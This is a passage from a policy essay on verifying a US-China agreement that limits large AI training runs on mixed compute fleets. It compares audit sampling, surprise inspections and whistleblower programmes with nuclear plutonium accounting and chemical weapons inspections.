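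At Google, though, ad training and other product work might bring the category to 30% of the fleet, and auditors' chance of drawing the run would fall to 64%. If the company labelled the run as customer traffic, this sample would never include it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be such a small part of the category that auditors would have only about a 3% chance of drawing it, even if the category were 11% of the fleet.

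Selecting a falsely described job for audit only helps if the auditor can tell that the description is false. The auditor would need to see the code or question the engineers, and could repeat part of the work where re-computation was available. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests starting with the jobs that use the most computing and auditing whether they are capabilities research. That makes sense for large runs, because an operator can't hide one among small jobs without splitting it up in the records. Checking which chips were exchanging data could expose the splitting.

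Inspectors could also visit without warning. If they came at random times, once a week on average, they would have a 91% chance of visiting at least once during a 17-day run, and about a one-in-three chance for a run lasting less than three days. But the scheduler can stop a job in the time it takes inspectors to walk from the gate to the machines, so they would need the right to freeze the site's logs and network records on arrival or, better, a copy that the operator could no longer change.

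The treaty could treat obstruction as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can assume the worst when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make such a refusal a procedural violation. An operator that said it had lost two weeks of logs would then face consequences even if nobody could show what its chips had been doing.

### Who would have to keep quiet

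A hidden run also needs people to prepare the data, start the job, deal with failures and label the run as something else. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. These three are the closest to being ready because they need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie.

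The formula for sampling records also shows why the number of accomplices matters. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 98% for 200 people, 64% for 50 and 18% for 10. An operator would choose people it trusted, so each person's chance of reporting might be far lower than 2%. It could also tell most of the people involved a cover story, which would be fairly easy on a mixed fleet because the technician who replaces a failed machine doesn't need to know whether it was training Gemini or an ad model. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a violation.

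Interviews would at least force those people to lie in person, and inspectors could compare their answers with the declaration. An engineer who supposedly spent three weeks improving ad models should be able to explain what changed. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help in future but could also be abused.

A domestic regulator can do more with these methods than a foreign verifier can. AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how American companies divide their computing power, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. The group would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside each company, and Lifland supports Amodei's call for resident evaluators.

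Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 law requires from large AI developers, then move them as soon as possible into financial reports or another channel that carries real liability. They expect that the chief executive and board would then check the figures themselves, to be sure they weren't lying. This could remove a lot of the error at an honest company with sloppy records.

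None of this deters a company whose own government has ordered the violation. That government won't prosecute the executives, and it might charge a whistleblower with espionage. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, confidential reporting channels and discuss how to protect whistleblowers from a hostile state, but an engineer who reported a violation would still take a very large personal risk. National intelligence has a great advantage here because it doesn't depend on the host government's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups it with the methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. However, a spy's report is harder to show to third parties than an inspector's.

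### Accounting for plutonium

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear power, because the same material can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and then checks their records. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

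The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for detecting the loss of that amount, based on how long the material would take to turn into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect a loss within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, which needs more processing, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

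In computing, the FLOP limit would serve as the significant quantity, and the length of the shortest feasible run would serve as the timeliness goal. A goal of one month would be too long if a run can finish in 17 days.

For each accounting period, the operator of a nuclear plant calculates:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero at a plant that handles liquids and powders, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes. The problem is worst at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract plutonium. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes a year. A measurement error of 1%, which is good for such a plant, is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to detect a loss over the year with 95% confidence while keeping false alarms to 5%, it would have to be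 about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kilograms, which is enough for 33 bombs.

An alarming amount of material can appear to be missing from a plant even when its operators are honest. Japan disclosed in 2003 that an older plant, at Tokai, had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium over about 25 years than its operators had calculated. The operators later reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms, and inspectors found no sign of diversion.

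Plutonium accounting at Rokkasho gives a fair idea of how hard it would be to account for a large fleet's computing. One significant quantity is 0.1% of the plutonium that the plant was designed to separate in a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 0.05% of what 3.8 million Ironwood chips could do in a year, so the two tasks are comparable. The IAEA's error is a sixth of the error Dean and Larsen hope for. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a hundred times harder to find by accounting, and nuclear inspectors have never had to attempt anything comparable.

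The IAEA supplements accounting at such plants with seals, cameras and inspectors who are present whenever the plant runs. It also takes measurements more often, so that the errors have less time to add up. The seals and cameras show that material has not left by an unexpected route, which makes a gap in the books less worrying. For a mixed fleet, locked network links around serving chips would serve a similar purpose by shrinking the part of the fleet where the accounts have to be nearly perfect.

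Accurate declarations do not rule out undeclared activity, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order, while Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. The agency later obtained wider rights to visit undeclared places and to ask about activities that involved no declared material. An inspector who checked only the declared jobs on a mixed fleet could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

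### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the case of a mixed fleet in one respect, because it covers an ordinary commercial industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make ink, but a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas. The convention sorts such chemicals into lists by their danger and commercial use. Plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must file a declaration every year, and so must many plants that make other organic chemicals.

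The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then inspects a sample of sites. Before the pandemic, it planned 241 industrial inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 sites were subject to inspection. At that rate, the average site would be inspected about once every 20 years, though the OPCW inspects plants that handle more dangerous chemicals more often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that about 100 people enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention.

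Companies accept this partly because the inspections are limited. Inspectors may take samples and read records, but a company can cover equipment or withhold papers unrelated to the treaty if it offers some other way to answer their questions. Under the same approach, called managed access, a data centre could let inspectors see which model a block of chips was running without showing them users' queries.

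The notice periods for chemical inspections would be too long for AI chips. Plants get 48 hours' warning for the more dangerous industrial chemicals and 120 hours for the rest. A chemical company can't easily clean every trace of a nerve agent from its pipes in five days, but an AI company could switch its chips from training to serving users within an hour or so.

Members may also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such rights when a great power backs the violator, and they want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. No government would then have to accuse China or the United States, though the false alarms from workload classification suggest that the trigger would have to be set very carefully.

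### How hard is a mixed fleet to verify in principle?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that whether states can limit a dual-use technology depends on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations.

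When outsiders can't easily tell a technology's uses apart, they need more intrusive inspections to detect a violation. Those inspections reveal more that a rival could exploit if the technology is highly integrated into other activities. States can cope with either problem alone. Close inspection of a technology with few other uses reveals little else, and a widespread technology whose military form is easy to recognise doesn't need close inspection. The hardest case is when both problems occur together, because any inspection good enough to detect cheating also gives too much away.

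If we replace "military use" with "frontier training" in Vaynman and Volpe's account of limits on military technology, a mixed fleet belongs in the worst category. The same TPU trains Gemini at night and answers searches in the morning, and the surrounding systems hold private queries, advertising secrets and the work of rival companies. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, fears that better AI could worsen the problem, because improved analysis would let inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same data. Harack also lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

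A company can partly choose its fleet's distinguishability and integration. If Google put serving on isolated cubes and large research jobs at separate sites, an inspector could recognise the permitted use from the wiring without reading anyone's searches. This would improve distinguishability and reduce integration, but it would also make the machines less flexible.

Large computing sites are also easier to verify than biological facilities, where verification has mostly failed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. Negotiators tried for years to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A weapons programme can use the same fermenters as a vaccine maker, in an ordinary building, and grow what it needs from a tiny sample.

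A pathogen can be grown from a sample, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes thousands of advanced chips, which come from very few factories, use a great deal of power and belong to a small number of companies. Daley notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible and that an agreement could oblige their owners to produce logs. The amount of computing is also much easier to measure than the danger of a pathogen.

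This advantage depends on the forbidden activity being large. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, training will gradually move to small, common sites, and inspectors would face a problem more like the biological one.

### Where the comparisons fail

Inspectors cannot go back and measure how a company used its chips. If someone weighs plutonium incorrectly in March, inspectors can usually weigh it again in April, and nuclear accounting ends with a closing stock that they can measure. Computing leaves no such stock. An inspector can only compare what the chips could have done with records of what they did, and if those records are missing or false, no later measurement can replace them.

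Nuclear and chemical work also leaves residues. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and look for particles of enriched uranium, which can survive for years. In Syria, OPCW inspectors found traces of undeclared chemicals connected with nerve agents in their samples. A TPU that trained a forbidden model last month and now serves search results would carry no such trace.

Forbidden training would still produce a trained model, but that model would be a file. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for 13 years after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles in 1987, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. A missile has to leave through the gate, while a trained model can be used inside the building or carried out on a small disk.

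Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that arms inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so the inspectorate would struggle to keep anyone who understood a TPU fleet well. They add that the chemical convention's procedures have largely held since 1997, but AI inspectors would have to keep revising theirs because the technology changes so quickly.

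The diplomatic situation also differs, because the IAEA's strict accounting applies to states that have given up nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have not. Each opens only the civilian nuclear sites it chooses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed a database of 33 arms control treaties and found that two-party agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. An American-Chinese deal would probably do the same, which would put each side's experts inside the other's most valuable data centres.

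### What both governments might accept

Experts can calculate how much a given check would miss, but governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither number came from seismology. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

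Daley proposes something more modest than a ban. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and a joint secretariat would compare narrow records of chip use with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Because declared runs could go ahead, operators would have less reason to hide them, so a margin of error that would ruin a ban might be acceptable. But a government that thinks it can win a lasting advantage would still prefer to keep its runs secret.

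The two governments agreed to talk about AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about intent, access and verification could easily disrupt those talks.

The best evidence of common ground among experts is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. They recommend turning broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. An audited declaration would presumably belong to the first, cryptographic evidence to the second, and equipment in the data centre to the third.

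They write that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both Washington and Beijing could accept will take more research, testing, and discussion with officials and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. That seems essential for a mixed fleet, since neither government has much reason to trust a device that only the other has examined.

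*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic about the final result, concluding that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an early system with known gaps that governments could close quickly once they had the political will. Such a system could start with fortnightly declarations from a few companies, with inspectors allowed to test a small block of chips.
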